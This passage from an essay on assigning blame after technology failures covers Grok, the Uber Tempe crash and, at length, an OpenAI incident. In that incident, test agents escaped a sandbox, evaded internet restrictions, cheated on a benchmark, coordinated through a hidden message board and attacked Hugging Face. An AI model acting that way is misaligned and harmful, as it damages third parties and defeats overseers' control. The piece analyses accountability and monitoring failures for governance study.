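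In July, Grok posted praise for Hitler. xAI apologised and, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, attributed the posts to an update containing "deprecated code" that left Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. Another possible cause is an instruction that someone at xAI wrote deliberately. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) notes that xAI had just told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 12 July, Musk, quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He was discussing the general difficulty of tuning Grok, so this doesn't flatly contradict the apology, but it gives the engineers a different problem to fix.

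In five months, xAI attributed three Grok failures to an employee, another unauthorised change and old code. None of these explanations is absurd on its own, but together they form a troubling pattern because xAI never attributed a failure to whoever was responsible for controlling changes to Grok. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025), a congressional task force rightly asked which of the checks promised in May the company had put in place.

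### The Uber crash and the moral crumple zone

The best-documented case of blame moving down a company's hierarchy followed a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It was designed not to apply emergency braking once it determined that a collision was imminent, and to rely on Vasquez to intervene instead. She had been looking down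 towards her phone and looked up about a second before impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. After the crash, Uber made them available again, and the NTSB found that this reduced the risk.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers, and no adequate way of handling automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Its chair, Robert Sumwalt, called the crash "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company, as quoted in Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019).

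Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but in September 2020 they charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports both sides' arguments at the hearing. The prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only". The defence replied that Uber had made a crash a matter of time by putting her in the car without a second employee.

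It is a misuse of the NTSB's "probable cause" to cite it as a verdict on Vasquez, because the NTSB, like air accident investigators with similar rules, does not assign fault. US law also bars its reports from civil suits for damages.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, used the Uber crash to illustrate a wider pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because nobody has to intend it. When a company designs a system to run by itself and keeps a person on hand for emergencies, the design already ensures that this person will look guilty when an emergency comes.

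The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island is a good example. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming human error. But the control room instruments didn't directly show the water level the operators needed to know, so they inferred it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also kept the plant running for weeks with a pipe that repeatedly clogged.

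Vasquez is a harder case than the Three Mile Island operators. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so she had more control than Elish's definition suggests and deserved some of the blame. But the NTSB also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber should have expected it from any driver. Her lawyers disputed part of the story, saying that she was reading a work messaging program while a television show played on another phone. Even on the prosecution's account, only one person received criminal penalties for a failure that the NTSB had traced to several decisions, most of them made by other people.

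Elish also describes a case in which no crumple zone formed. In the 1980s, faulty software in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine led technicians to give patients massive overdoses. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first one, inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish infers that crumple zones tend to form soon after a highly publicised accident. In Tempe, the police chief told a reporter soon after the crash that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The software failures became public two months later, in an NTSB preliminary report.

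At OpenAI, the on-call staff of 27 June are the obvious candidates for this treatment, because they were closest to the alarm and their advice to continue is on record.

### Moving blame onto the machine

A company can also blame its AI for a failure. The researcher Kate Crawford calls this "accountability laundering" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*).

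Nguyen and colleagues make the fullest case against such language in the OpenAI investigations. They argue that a model's outputs reflect no independent intent, knowledge or agency, and result from human processes and decisions. An agent can take a long series of actions without anyone approving each one, but people at OpenAI set its goals and limits. Calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned" therefore misplaces the cause. They propose calling what happened "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards, the kind the law can already hold companies accountable for.

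The paper warns that the order of questions in an investigation can help a company avoid blame. If officials first ask why the model behaved as it did, they face a technical problem that the company understands far better than they do, and the company can present liability as a new and difficult question. Starting with who loosened the rules and who resumed the tests gives officials questions they know how to investigate. The paper also says there is no evidence that anyone would have been unable to control the agents.

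Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, goes further and says that AI cannot take independent actions and that OpenAI's agents apparently broke no restrictions. Higgins was discussing incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September, and relied on the wording of a post by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. This argument doesn't work for July, when the agents got around restrictions on internet access.

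The reply to Nguyen and colleagues is that models do act in ways nobody intended, and an investigation has to explain those actions too. According to OpenAI's August account, most of the agents already had the correct answer to their task, which they had obtained by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read the benchmark's published code and believed that the grader would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. No manager ordered this, and an investigator who looked only at approvals and rotas would miss both the agents' reason for the attack and one of the repairs, which is to reward models for reporting a broken task and stopping.

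OpenAI also ran an experiment after the incident that supports both sides. It measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the hacking benchmark. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. This supports the view that the company had the means to make the behaviour much rarer and hadn't used them, although someone had to study the model to find that out.

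*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that predates the article by Nguyen and colleagues, treats the model's behaviour and the weak controls as parts of one problem. That seems right, because the behaviour often results from people's decisions. OpenAI later found that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. People chose what that run rewarded and how closely to watch it. "The model was misaligned" fairly describes the result, but a board should then ask about those two choices.

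Nguyen and colleagues are therefore right about where an inquiry into accountability should start, especially since the METR and Redwood review has already covered the agents. But the agents' behaviour still matters, and taking their argument to mean otherwise would leave the next developer to discover the same behaviour for itself.

### Moving blame outward

In its August account, OpenAI also draws attention to other companies. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in the shared software store, which another firm had supplied. They got into Hugging Face partly through flaws in its systems. OpenAI wrote that the risks "extend beyond OpenAI and will require the attention of the whole industry".

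All of this is true as far as anyone can tell. The supplier's flaws explain how the agents escaped, but not why OpenAI put a service with internet access within their reach or why it resumed testing on 7 July. All large software has undiscovered flaws, and a company testing hacking agents has more reason than most to plan for them.

Saying that the whole industry faces the same danger is an even weaker excuse, because a careful developer should have prepared for a danger that common. Nguyen and colleagues point out an awkward example. OpenAI's agents had just found several of the company's vulnerabilities before the company did. At the Black Hat security conference, its researchers then warned that attackers would soon deploy groups of agents deliberately, and gave defenders the good advice to put more effort than their adversaries into finding their own vulnerabilities.

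Blame can also shift to the public. Google published the accident record of its self-driving cars between 2015 and 2017 and attributed nearly all the accidents to human drivers. Elish noticed that surprisingly many were rear-end collisions, and suggested that the cars might be driving more cautiously than the people behind them expected. The other drivers may well have been legally at fault, but the cars' caution could still have contributed to the accidents.

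### Whether deflecting blame works

Experimental evidence suggests that leaders who deflect blame may be acting against their own interests. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, ran survey experiments on how people respond to elected executives after a crisis, using both stylised and real cases. Executives who accepted responsibility kept more public support than those who blamed others, such as bureaucrats. Accepting blame seems to have worked by improving people's view of the executive's character.

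These experiments tested politicians, and the effect Miller and Reeves found may not carry over in full to a company that blames its AI. A model is a convenient target because, unlike a bureaucrat, it can't publicly contradict whoever blames it. But the company built the model and probably sells something similar, so customers may hear "our AI did it" as an admission of fault.

Companies and their managers also have more than public support at stake. A company's lawyers worry that a plaintiff could use an admission against it, and a manager may lose their job over a confession that helps the company's reputation. That may be why people keep deflecting blame even if doing so reduces support for their organisation. A board that wants candour has to consider the manager's incentives as well as its own.

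### How regulators avoid blame

Regulators have the same incentives as companies to avoid blame, and a regulator investigating a failure may be partly responsible for it. The NTSB named the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing as a factor in Herzberg's death. It could do so easily because it does not regulate anyone and had no decisions of its own to defend.

A regulator can quietly avoid blame by delegating, because it can't be wrong about a car's safety if it never judges it. Before the Uber crash, federal officials had relied largely on guidance to oversee the testing of self-driving cars, and some states had written their own requirements to fill the gap. The federal road safety agency published three versions of its policy on automated vehicles, but the NTSB found that none provided a way to evaluate a system. Delegation can also be legitimate. The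 NTSB recommended that Arizona appoint a group of experts to assess applications for testing. Whether such delegation is legitimate depends on whether the state must still approve or refuse each application after the experts report.

Relying on voluntary promises has a similar appeal, since a company that breaks its promise takes the blame. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that the federal agency require companies testing on public roads to submit safety assessments, and that it evaluate them. The following August, Uber pledged to publish more safety information in an update to its assessment, which was still voluntary, as Laing (2020) reported in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*.

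A regulator may also avoid blame by not asking for information. IAPS points out that no federal rule requires AI developers to report on their internal models or on incidents involving them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) warns that authorities may never learn of incidents that laboratories identify. Nobody can accuse an agency of ignoring a report it had no right to receive, so officials have less reason to demand that right than the risk justifies.

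The most visible way to avoid blame is to punish one company. After Herzberg's death, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, barred Uber from testing self-driving cars in the state. The ban was defensible given what Uber had done, but it didn't restrict other companies' tests. Twenty months after the crash, the NTSB was still recommending that Arizona require every developer to apply for permission to test and submit a plan for managing inattentive operators. Officials now pursuing OpenAI could repeat this mistake. A large penalty would look decisive and might be deserved, but other developers could still run similar tests under the old rules.

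### Reading a company's first statement

The first statement after a failure is usually short, and its writers know little about what happened. It is unfair to expect a full account, but readers can still ask useful questions.

- Do people appear in it? If the model "escaped" and the tests "resumed", ask who ran the tests and who resumed them.
- If it blames an employee, does it explain how one person could do this alone, and who was supposed to check?
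- If it blames the model, does it give the conditions under which people were running it? OpenAI did reasonably well here: its July statement disclosed that it had reduced the models' refusals to carry out cyberattacks.
- If it blames a supplier or the state of the industry, what other protection did the company have, and why did that fail too?
- Does it separate what the company knows from what it is guessing, and give a date for the rest?
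- Can outsiders check the promised repair? Anyone can look for xAI's published prompts, though DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, warned that publishing them might turn out to be "transparency theater". xAI's promise of "additional checks" gave outsiders nothing to look at.
- Has the company offered a similar explanation before, and did it make the repair it promised then?

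A bad answer to one of these questions is weak evidence of guilt, because legal advice or haste can cause the same omissions. Several bad answers that remain in the second and third statements are much stronger evidence.

Sometimes an explanation that sounds like an excuse is correct. A hospital that said "the machine did it" about a Therac-25 overdose was telling the truth, because its technicians could not see the malfunction. Employees occasionally bypass a sound control on purpose, and suppliers sometimes ship flaws that no reasonable customer would have caught. Such an explanation is credible when evidence from outside the company supports it and it explains both the initial error and why the company's safeguards didn't catch it. It is more credible if the company acted as though it believed the explanation. OpenAI's conduct supports its claim about the software store in this way, because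 it reported the flaw to the vendor.

When a company blames a rogue employee, the change log is often enough to judge the claim. The company is probably right if the log shows that the employee used stolen credentials to get past a review that had stopped other people. But if dozens of colleagues had skipped the same review that month, the employee was following common practice, and the board should ask who let the review lapse.

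## Deciding who was responsible, from staff on call to the board

Once the safety inquiry has established what happened, the smaller inquiry into people's conduct can start. Its panel has to decide which of many acts and omissions were reasonable at the time. Airlines, railways and hospitals have tests for this. These work fairly well for a pilot or a signal technician, but they need changes before a panel can use them on the people who set deadlines and choose which safeguards to pay for.

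### Recording each decision

The panel should go through the events decision by decision. If it goes person by person, it will tend to start with whoever stood nearest to the failure and look for that person's mistakes. A decision belongs on the list if a different choice would probably have prevented the harm, limited it or brought it to light sooner. A choice to do nothing counts. For each decision, the panel writes down:

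1. Who made it, by role, and whether that person decided, advised or carried out an instruction.
2. What they knew at that hour, and what they could have found out with reasonable effort.
3. What authority they had, and whether they knew they had it. An engineer who is able to stop a test may believe that only a director is allowed to.
4. Which rule applied, and whether colleagues normally followed it.
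5. What pressure they were under, such as a release date, a short-staffed shift or the memory of what happened to the last person who stopped a test.

Accounts differ on what OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that they "advised" that there was no need to stop the hacking test. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reported that they "determined" this. Nguyen and colleagues headed their entry for the day "Monitoring alert overridden". The difference matters because an adviser shares responsibility with whoever accepted the advice, while overriding an alert suggests that someone understood it and set it aside. Both outside accounts draw on OpenAI's report, so the differences probably come from paraphrase. A panel should check the messages that staff sent that day.

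### Reason's decision tree and Marx's three categories

The best-known test is a decision tree that the psychologist James Reason set out in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997). The panel works through it separately for each act that contributed to an accident or near miss.

1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, this is sabotage or something like it, and probably a matter for the police.
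2. Had the person taken alcohol or unauthorised drugs? That makes them highly culpable, though less so if they were treating a medical condition.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? If the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, the act may have been reckless. If not, the fault lies more with the system.
4. Would a comparable colleague have done the same? If not, the panel looks for gaps in the person's training, selection or experience. Where it finds them, the error is largely blameless. Where it doesn't, the person may have been negligent.
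5. If a colleague would have done the same, does the person have a history of unsafe acts? A history adds no blame for this act, but it may point to retraining or a different job.

The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. The panel asks whether someone else from the same field, with similar qualifications and experience, would have behaved differently given how events looked at the time. Reason also suggests asking the person's peers whether they could be sure of not making the same error, and blame is inappropriate if they couldn't.

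Someone can fail the test without bearing most of the blame. The technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London would have failed it, but he had largely taught himself the job, without adequate training or supervision, so Reason attributes most of the fault to the system.

Reason would punish sabotage and dangerous drug use severely. He treats possible recklessness and possible negligence as a grey area requiring careful judgement. He considers anything milder blameless unless there are aggravating circumstances, and thinks this covers perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts. He bases that figure on experience rather than a count, so nobody should use it as a quota. In 1978 the English judge Lord Denning took the opposite view, ruling that in some jobs a single lapse from a very high standard is enough to justify dismissal. Reason replies that every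 pilot and control room operator will lapse eventually, so the rule would justify dismissing all of them.

David Marx, an aircraft engineer who took a law degree, developed a simpler scheme that many hospitals now use, which sorts conduct into three kinds. Human error is an unintended slip, and the person who made it needs support. At-risk behaviour is a choice whose danger the person doesn't see or wrongly thinks is justified. That person needs coaching, and the organisation should remove whatever made the risky choice attractive. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and it is the only kind that calls for punishment.

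The two schemes can disagree. Suppose an engineer skips a workable check because everyone on the team skips it. Under Reason's third question this may be reckless, but Marx would call it at-risk behaviour unless the engineer recognised the danger. Marx's answer seems better for AI developers. People who have watched hundreds of tests end harmlessly will gradually stop finding alerts alarming, and punishing one person won't change that.

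### Extending the tests to managers

Reason's culpability tree can clear managers too easily, because they cannot break a rule they never wrote. A hypothetical head of research who left a dangerous test unmonitored would be found blameless under the tree if they intended no harm, were sober, broke no procedure, and did what counterparts at rival companies would probably have done. That result is absurd if the manager had a large budget, months to think about the test and a written warning.

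Reason designed the tree for individual unsafe acts, and most of his work concerns the organisational conditions behind them, so this is mainly a problem with how people use it. The inquiry should continue after a finding of "system-induced" error, because somebody chose the training, the staffing and the tools. Each time the panel reaches that result, it should open a new entry for whoever had authority over the faulty condition. It should keep going upward, sometimes as far as the board, until it finds no one else who could have changed the condition and had a reasonable way of knowing about it.

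Britain's railway operator, Network Rail, already does part of this. *A Guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart* (2013) has the investigator apply four tests in turn, covering deliberate harm, foresight, substitution and personal history. The answers lead to recommended actions for both the individual and their manager.

For managers, the panel should replace the question about breaking procedures with several others:

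- Did the manager choose the deadline, the staffing level or the missing safeguard, or did someone above impose it?
- Did the manager know about the risk? If not, had they set up any way of hearing about it?
- What would the safer option have cost in money or time?
- Did anyone warn them, and what did they do next?

Executives should be held to a stricter standard than staff on call because they usually have weeks to decide and can ask for advice. Staff on call may have to decide within minutes, at night, with one screen of data.

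The substitution test is also fairer if it compares executives with people who manage dangerous tests in other fields, or with what their own company had promised to do. Comparing them with executives at rival laboratories could let the whole industry excuse itself by being equally careless. Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed, in the weeks after the July incident, that their models had hacked real systems during testing, so an executive from a rival laboratory might have made the same choices as OpenAI's.

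### Judging a decision without knowing how it ended

These tests require the panel to reconstruct how things looked at the time, which people do badly. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975, in experiments reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes was. One group did not know the outcome. Each of the other groups read that a particular outcome had occurred, which was often false.

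Students who didn't know how a war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, being told that an outcome had happened raised its estimated likelihood, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Fischhoff's next experiment is more relevant to a panel. He gave 80 students the outcomes and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing them. The gap was still 9.2 points, not significantly smaller than before. Another 94 students tried to predict the answers of people who didn't know the outcome, and those who had read an outcome were off by 8.7 points. An investigator does much the same when asking what a reasonable engineer would have expected.

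Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the account said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. For the same reason, a May report of an agent leaving messages probably looks more significant to someone reading it in August.

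Attempts to replicate *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* have had mixed results. The replication database run by the open-science group FORRT lists three. Two count as failures, and one of those concluded that the original finding has low replicability. The third, with 890 participants, repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, and found a clear effect. A panel also has to try to ignore the outcome, so it would be unwise to assume that it is immune to hindsight bias.

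A second bias, outcome bias, affects the grade itself. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, ran five studies in which undergraduates judged other people's medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a surgeon offers a 55-year-old man a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and extend his life but kills 8% of patients. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. They still rated the thinking as better, or the decision maker as more competent, when the result was good. Those who were asked said outcomes should not affect their ratings, but they did. The first study had only 20 participants. A preregistered online replication with 692 people found the effect again, at roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, even among people who said outcomes shouldn't count.

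The best safeguard is to hide the outcome from panel members until they have written down what they would have done and graded the decision. Someone outside the panel prepares a file for each decision, ending at the moment of choice. The file needs to contain everything the decision-maker had in front of them, including alerts that turned out to mean nothing, because a file with only one alert would give the answer away.

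Nobody on OpenAI's board can forget what happened to Hugging Face. A company in that position could send disguised case files to experienced engineers elsewhere, mixed with similar decisions that ended harmlessly. The substitution test would then be closer to a measurement, because the company would no longer have to imagine what other engineers would have done. If eight out of ten outside engineers would have let the test continue, it is hard to call the people who did so negligent.

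The panel can still legitimately use the outcome to choose which decisions to examine. The outcome may also reveal that someone missed information they could easily have obtained, since real decision makers, unlike the surgeon in the experiment, don't always look at everything available to them.

The standard for judging the response to the July incident shifted from one account to the next. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a post the same day that they "should have". The Next Web went further with its headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, which added a claim about prevention. A panel has to settle separately whether someone could have responded earlier, whether they should have, and whether responding would have prevented the intrusion.

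### The four decisions in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The public record contains only part of what the panel would need to assess the decisions that mattered most. OpenAI is the main source for all of them, because Wijk and colleagues did not examine what the company's staff decided.

| Decision | Who made it | What they knew | Rule and authority | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: training continues after a team sees the message board | A team saw it; whom it told is not public | An agent was using the board, and there was some forbidden internet access | Not public | Not public |
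| 27 June: the hacking test continues after an alert | On-call staff advised it; who accepted the advice is not public | Agents were probing the network and using the software store to move through it | Not public | Not public |
| 7 July: the hacking tests resume | Not public | The store had suffered an administrator-level takeover; other knowledge is unclear | Not public | Not public |
| Before July: the tests run without monitoring of the models' reasoning | Not public | The usual safeguards were off; other knowledge is unclear | OpenAI introduced a general requirement only afterwards | Executives reportedly said that tests had to move quickly |

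#### The observation in late May

Nothing suggests the team meant harm, so the substitution test matters most here. Another research team might well have let the training continue. OpenAI found that most cheating in training consists of looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of code, so a team could have seen forbidden internet access as a familiar nuisance. The agents also hadn't needed to break into anything to set up the message board, because OpenAI had given them a shared login to the store.

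The panel would most likely find a blameless or system-induced error. It would then ask who should have told research teams where to report such behaviour, and who approved the shared login. That finding assumes the team told nobody with the power to act. If the team did report what it had seen and a manager dismissed the report, the manager needs a separate entry. The public record doesn't establish that the team kept quiet or that anyone senior ignored a report.

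#### The decision to continue on 27 June

The on-call staff have a reasonable defense. They had traced the alert to a test of hacking ability, which is bound to set off security tools, and they didn't know that agents had gained administrator access the day before. But they had also found agents communicating and moving through a network that was supposed to contain them, and a cautious engineer might have stopped the test for that reason alone.

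Under Marx's scheme, this looks like at-risk behaviour at most. Calling it reckless would require evidence that the staff recognised a serious danger and carried on anyway, and no such evidence is public. The record also doesn't show that they broke a rule. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They should have stopped by that standard, but it would be unfair to apply it to people who were on call two months before the company announced it.

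It is also unclear how much difference stopping would have made. According to OpenAI, the agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July came from a model that had trained while the first board and the internet route were available. Stopping one test in June would not have undone that training. It might have given responders time to discover the takeover of the store a week earlier, but that would not necessarily have prevented the intrusion.

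#### The restart on 7 July

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or see the significance of agents communicating with one another. If that is true, they were not reckless about it, because recklessness requires consciously disregarding a known danger.

But the statement covers only the leaders of incident response, who may not have approved the restart. A research manager might have made that decision, and OpenAI has not disclosed what research managers knew. The statement also describes what was apparent to the leaders, whereas the test for negligence is what they should have found out. After someone takes over an internal service, an obvious question is whether anything odd has happened there recently. A search of the alerts from the previous fortnight should have turned up the one from 27 June, but it is not public whether anyone searched.

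The substitution test for the restart should use someone who runs tests on hacking agents, rather than an ordinary security manager. Security teams routinely fix a flaw and put a service back into use, which counts in the restart's favour. But the attackers in this case were agents that the company still had and was about to set the same kind of task again. Someone experienced in testing such agents would probably have wanted more than two days before restarting.

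This could turn out to be negligence by a manager, at-risk behaviour, or a sound decision by someone whose colleagues had briefed them badly. The record is not enough to determine which. Nor is it enough to establish that the restart happened because of a release date, since the newspaper account of executives wanting quick tests is about warnings made months earlier.

#### The missing monitoring

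OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning did not run on these hacking tests, and nobody on call could have changed that during an alert. Someone had either decided where to run the monitoring or let its coverage develop without a decision.

No one would be at fault in this case under the criteria for front-line staff, because no rule appears to have required monitoring. The questions for managers are more useful, because the tests ran with reduced safeguards, which was a reason to watch them more closely than ordinary work. Two employees reportedly gave a warning about monitoring. An executive who understood that warning and left the tests unmonitored to save time would be much more culpable than the on-call staff.

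Managers may also have made an honest misjudgement. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents worked, and managers may reasonably have relied on that. OpenAI's estimate of how early today's monitoring would have raised the alarm also needs some care, because during its investigation the company used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The tools that managers could have switched on in June may have been worse. Without the budget discussions and the warnings themselves, the record cannot support a finding that any executive was reckless.

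#### The board

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, sits between the operational teams and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It assesses whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations to management. OpenAI has not said whether the group or the committee had examined the safeguards for these tests before July.

Directors don't approve individual test runs, so the panel should judge them by the information they requested. If the committee asked for reports on dangerous internal tests and received misleading ones, management is mainly at fault. The committee is at fault if it never asked how the company contained models while testing their ability to hack.

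On present evidence, the on-call staff look less culpable than whoever decided what the monitoring would cover, and the restart deserves the closest questioning. This is a reason to interview managers first, though not a finding against any of them.

### Who draws the line

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects to this whole approach. In *Just culture* (2008), he argues that people create culpability when they choose one description of what happened over the others, so an investigator cannot find it in the act itself. For him, the critical question is therefore who gets to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, rather than where the line falls.

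Dekker gives the example of a British surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three patients died during or soon after operations. Prosecutors charged the surgeon with manslaughter. The deaths could also have been a sign that the country integrated foreign doctors badly, or that the hospital lacked quality control. The surgeon testified that medical students had helped in place of regular junior staff. Each explanation leads to a different remedy, and a trial follows only from blaming the surgeon.

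Dekker thinks Reason's questions have the same problem. Workers constantly adapt written procedures to real conditions, so calling an adaptation a "violation" assumes that the rule was right. What one person calls deficient training may be normal for the industry. In an interview with PSNet, a patient safety website, he adds that what seems just to one person can seem deeply unjust to another.

He is right that the tests require judgement at almost every step, and the July incident supports him. OpenAI at first treated it mainly as a security matter, which directs attention to firewalls and passwords, whereas describing it as misalignment directs attention to the people who designed the training. Whoever chooses the description therefore largely determines who is held responsible.

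But the position of the line still matters. A panel with no written test would have even more freedom to pick the description that suited it. Dekker himself accepts that questions like Reason's may be a good start. People who disagree about where negligence begins can still agree that an engineer who deletes logs to hide a breach has gone well past that point.

An AI developer should choose the panel as carefully as the test. Dekker suggests that the person's direct manager should not necessarily be the first to deal with them, and that peers should have a say. He also warns against letting a regulator decide whom to prosecute, because the regulator may have contributed to the incident and may want to blame an individual. A board that approved the safety budget is in a similar position. The panel should have a chair from outside the company, at least one engineer who has worked on call, and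 nobody whose decisions are on the list. The person under review should be able to read the file, reply to it and appeal.

Some of the engineers should also come from outside the company, because colleagues share habits. If everyone at a company restarts tests after an alarm, they will all tell the panel that they would have done the same.

Dekker proposes abolishing financial and professional penalties after incidents so that staff will report them. He was writing mainly about nurses, pilots and air traffic controllers, who work under conditions that other people set. An executive who sets such conditions has a much weaker claim to the same protection.

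### Assigning responsibility in advance

A panel's work is much easier if the company decided who was responsible for each risk before anything went wrong. Deciding in advance also reduces hindsight bias, because nobody can adjust the assignments to fit the outcome.

Signatories to the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, including OpenAI, commit to defining who is responsible, at every level of the organisation, for managing the gravest risks from the most capable models. The code separates four jobs. In the arrangement it recommends, a committee of the board oversees how the company manages the risks. Executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research, are responsible for managing them and delegate parts of that job to operational managers. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and must not also run research or product development.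 Internal auditors or their equivalent check whether the whole arrangement is adequate and report what they find. The company must give all these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Under such an arrangement, the head of research would be accountable for the restart on 7 July and would have to explain it, even if a subordinate had approved it. The panel would still need the tests to find out who was culpable, since the head of research may have set sensible rules that the subordinate broke.

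The code's four jobs are too broad to guide staff on call at night, so a developer also needs a short list of recurring decisions, such as switching off a safeguard, continuing after an alarm and restarting after a breach. For each decision, the list should name the role responsible, a deputy for nights and holidays, and what that person must know before deciding. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

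Anyone assigned responsibility for a decision must have the authority to make it. Dekker points out that organisations often hold people accountable for the consequences of actions they had too little power to choose, and that this can happen to managers too. If on-call staff need a director's permission to stop a test, the panel should ask why the director didn't stop it. If staff can stop it themselves, the company has to tell them so before their first shift.

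## Whether the departure of leaders changes anything

There is little evidence that removing a senior leader makes an organisation safer. It is a board's quickest response once a panel has worked out who was responsible, since it takes an afternoon, while rebuilding a test environment takes months. It is also often what newspapers and legislators ask for first.

### Why people leave after a failure

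Press reports tend to call every exit a departure, but outsiders can infer different things depending on why the person left.

- **A leader resigns to accept responsibility.** This signals that someone at the top thinks the failure was serious, but outsiders learn little from it about the cause. Lord Carrington resigned as Britain's foreign secretary three days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. An official inquiry reported the following January and did not blame the government for the invasion.
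- **A board removes a leader.** This signals that the board has the power to act and is willing to use it. It may also mean that the directors would like attention to settle on someone other than themselves.
- **An employee resigns in protest.** The employee is accusing the people who stay, and may give outsiders information they could not get otherwise. The accusation is more credible if leaving is expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, was prepared to give up shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth to avoid signing a promise not to criticise the company.

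Companies often present a removal as a resignation or a retirement. *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) gives the example of Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, whose board told him to retire or be removed. The board had no permanent successor ready and appointed two interim chiefs, which suggests that the retirement was not planned.

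### What researchers have measured

Some of the oldest research on the question is about baseball. Grusky (1963), in *Managerial Succession and Organizational Effectiveness*, found that major-league teams that changed managers more often tended to do worse. He thought that losing gets managers fired and that the upheaval then causes more losing. The sociologists William Gamson and Norman Scotch replied in *Scapegoating in Baseball* (1964) that the manager might make little difference. They looked at teams that changed managers in mid-season and argued that the firing was a ritual that calmed the fans, while the team's prospects still depended on longer-term decisions made above the manager. They had few cases, so this is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding, but any board should consider it before firing someone.

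Politicians have a more obvious reason to perform the ritual, which is that a resignation can win back support. *The Corrective Effect of Ministerial Resignations on Government Popularity* (Dewan and Dowding, 2005) found that resignations raise the popularity of British governments once the damage from the scandal itself is taken into account. Ministers tend to resign over the worst scandals, so a simple comparison could show governments losing support after resignations even if resigning helped. Dewan and Dowding therefore used ministers' ages as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects whether a minister resigns but should not otherwise affect the government's popularity. The method would fail if age affected popularity in some other way. For example, older ministers may hold more senior posts, and a scandal involving a chancellor could do more harm than the same scandal involving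 a junior minister.

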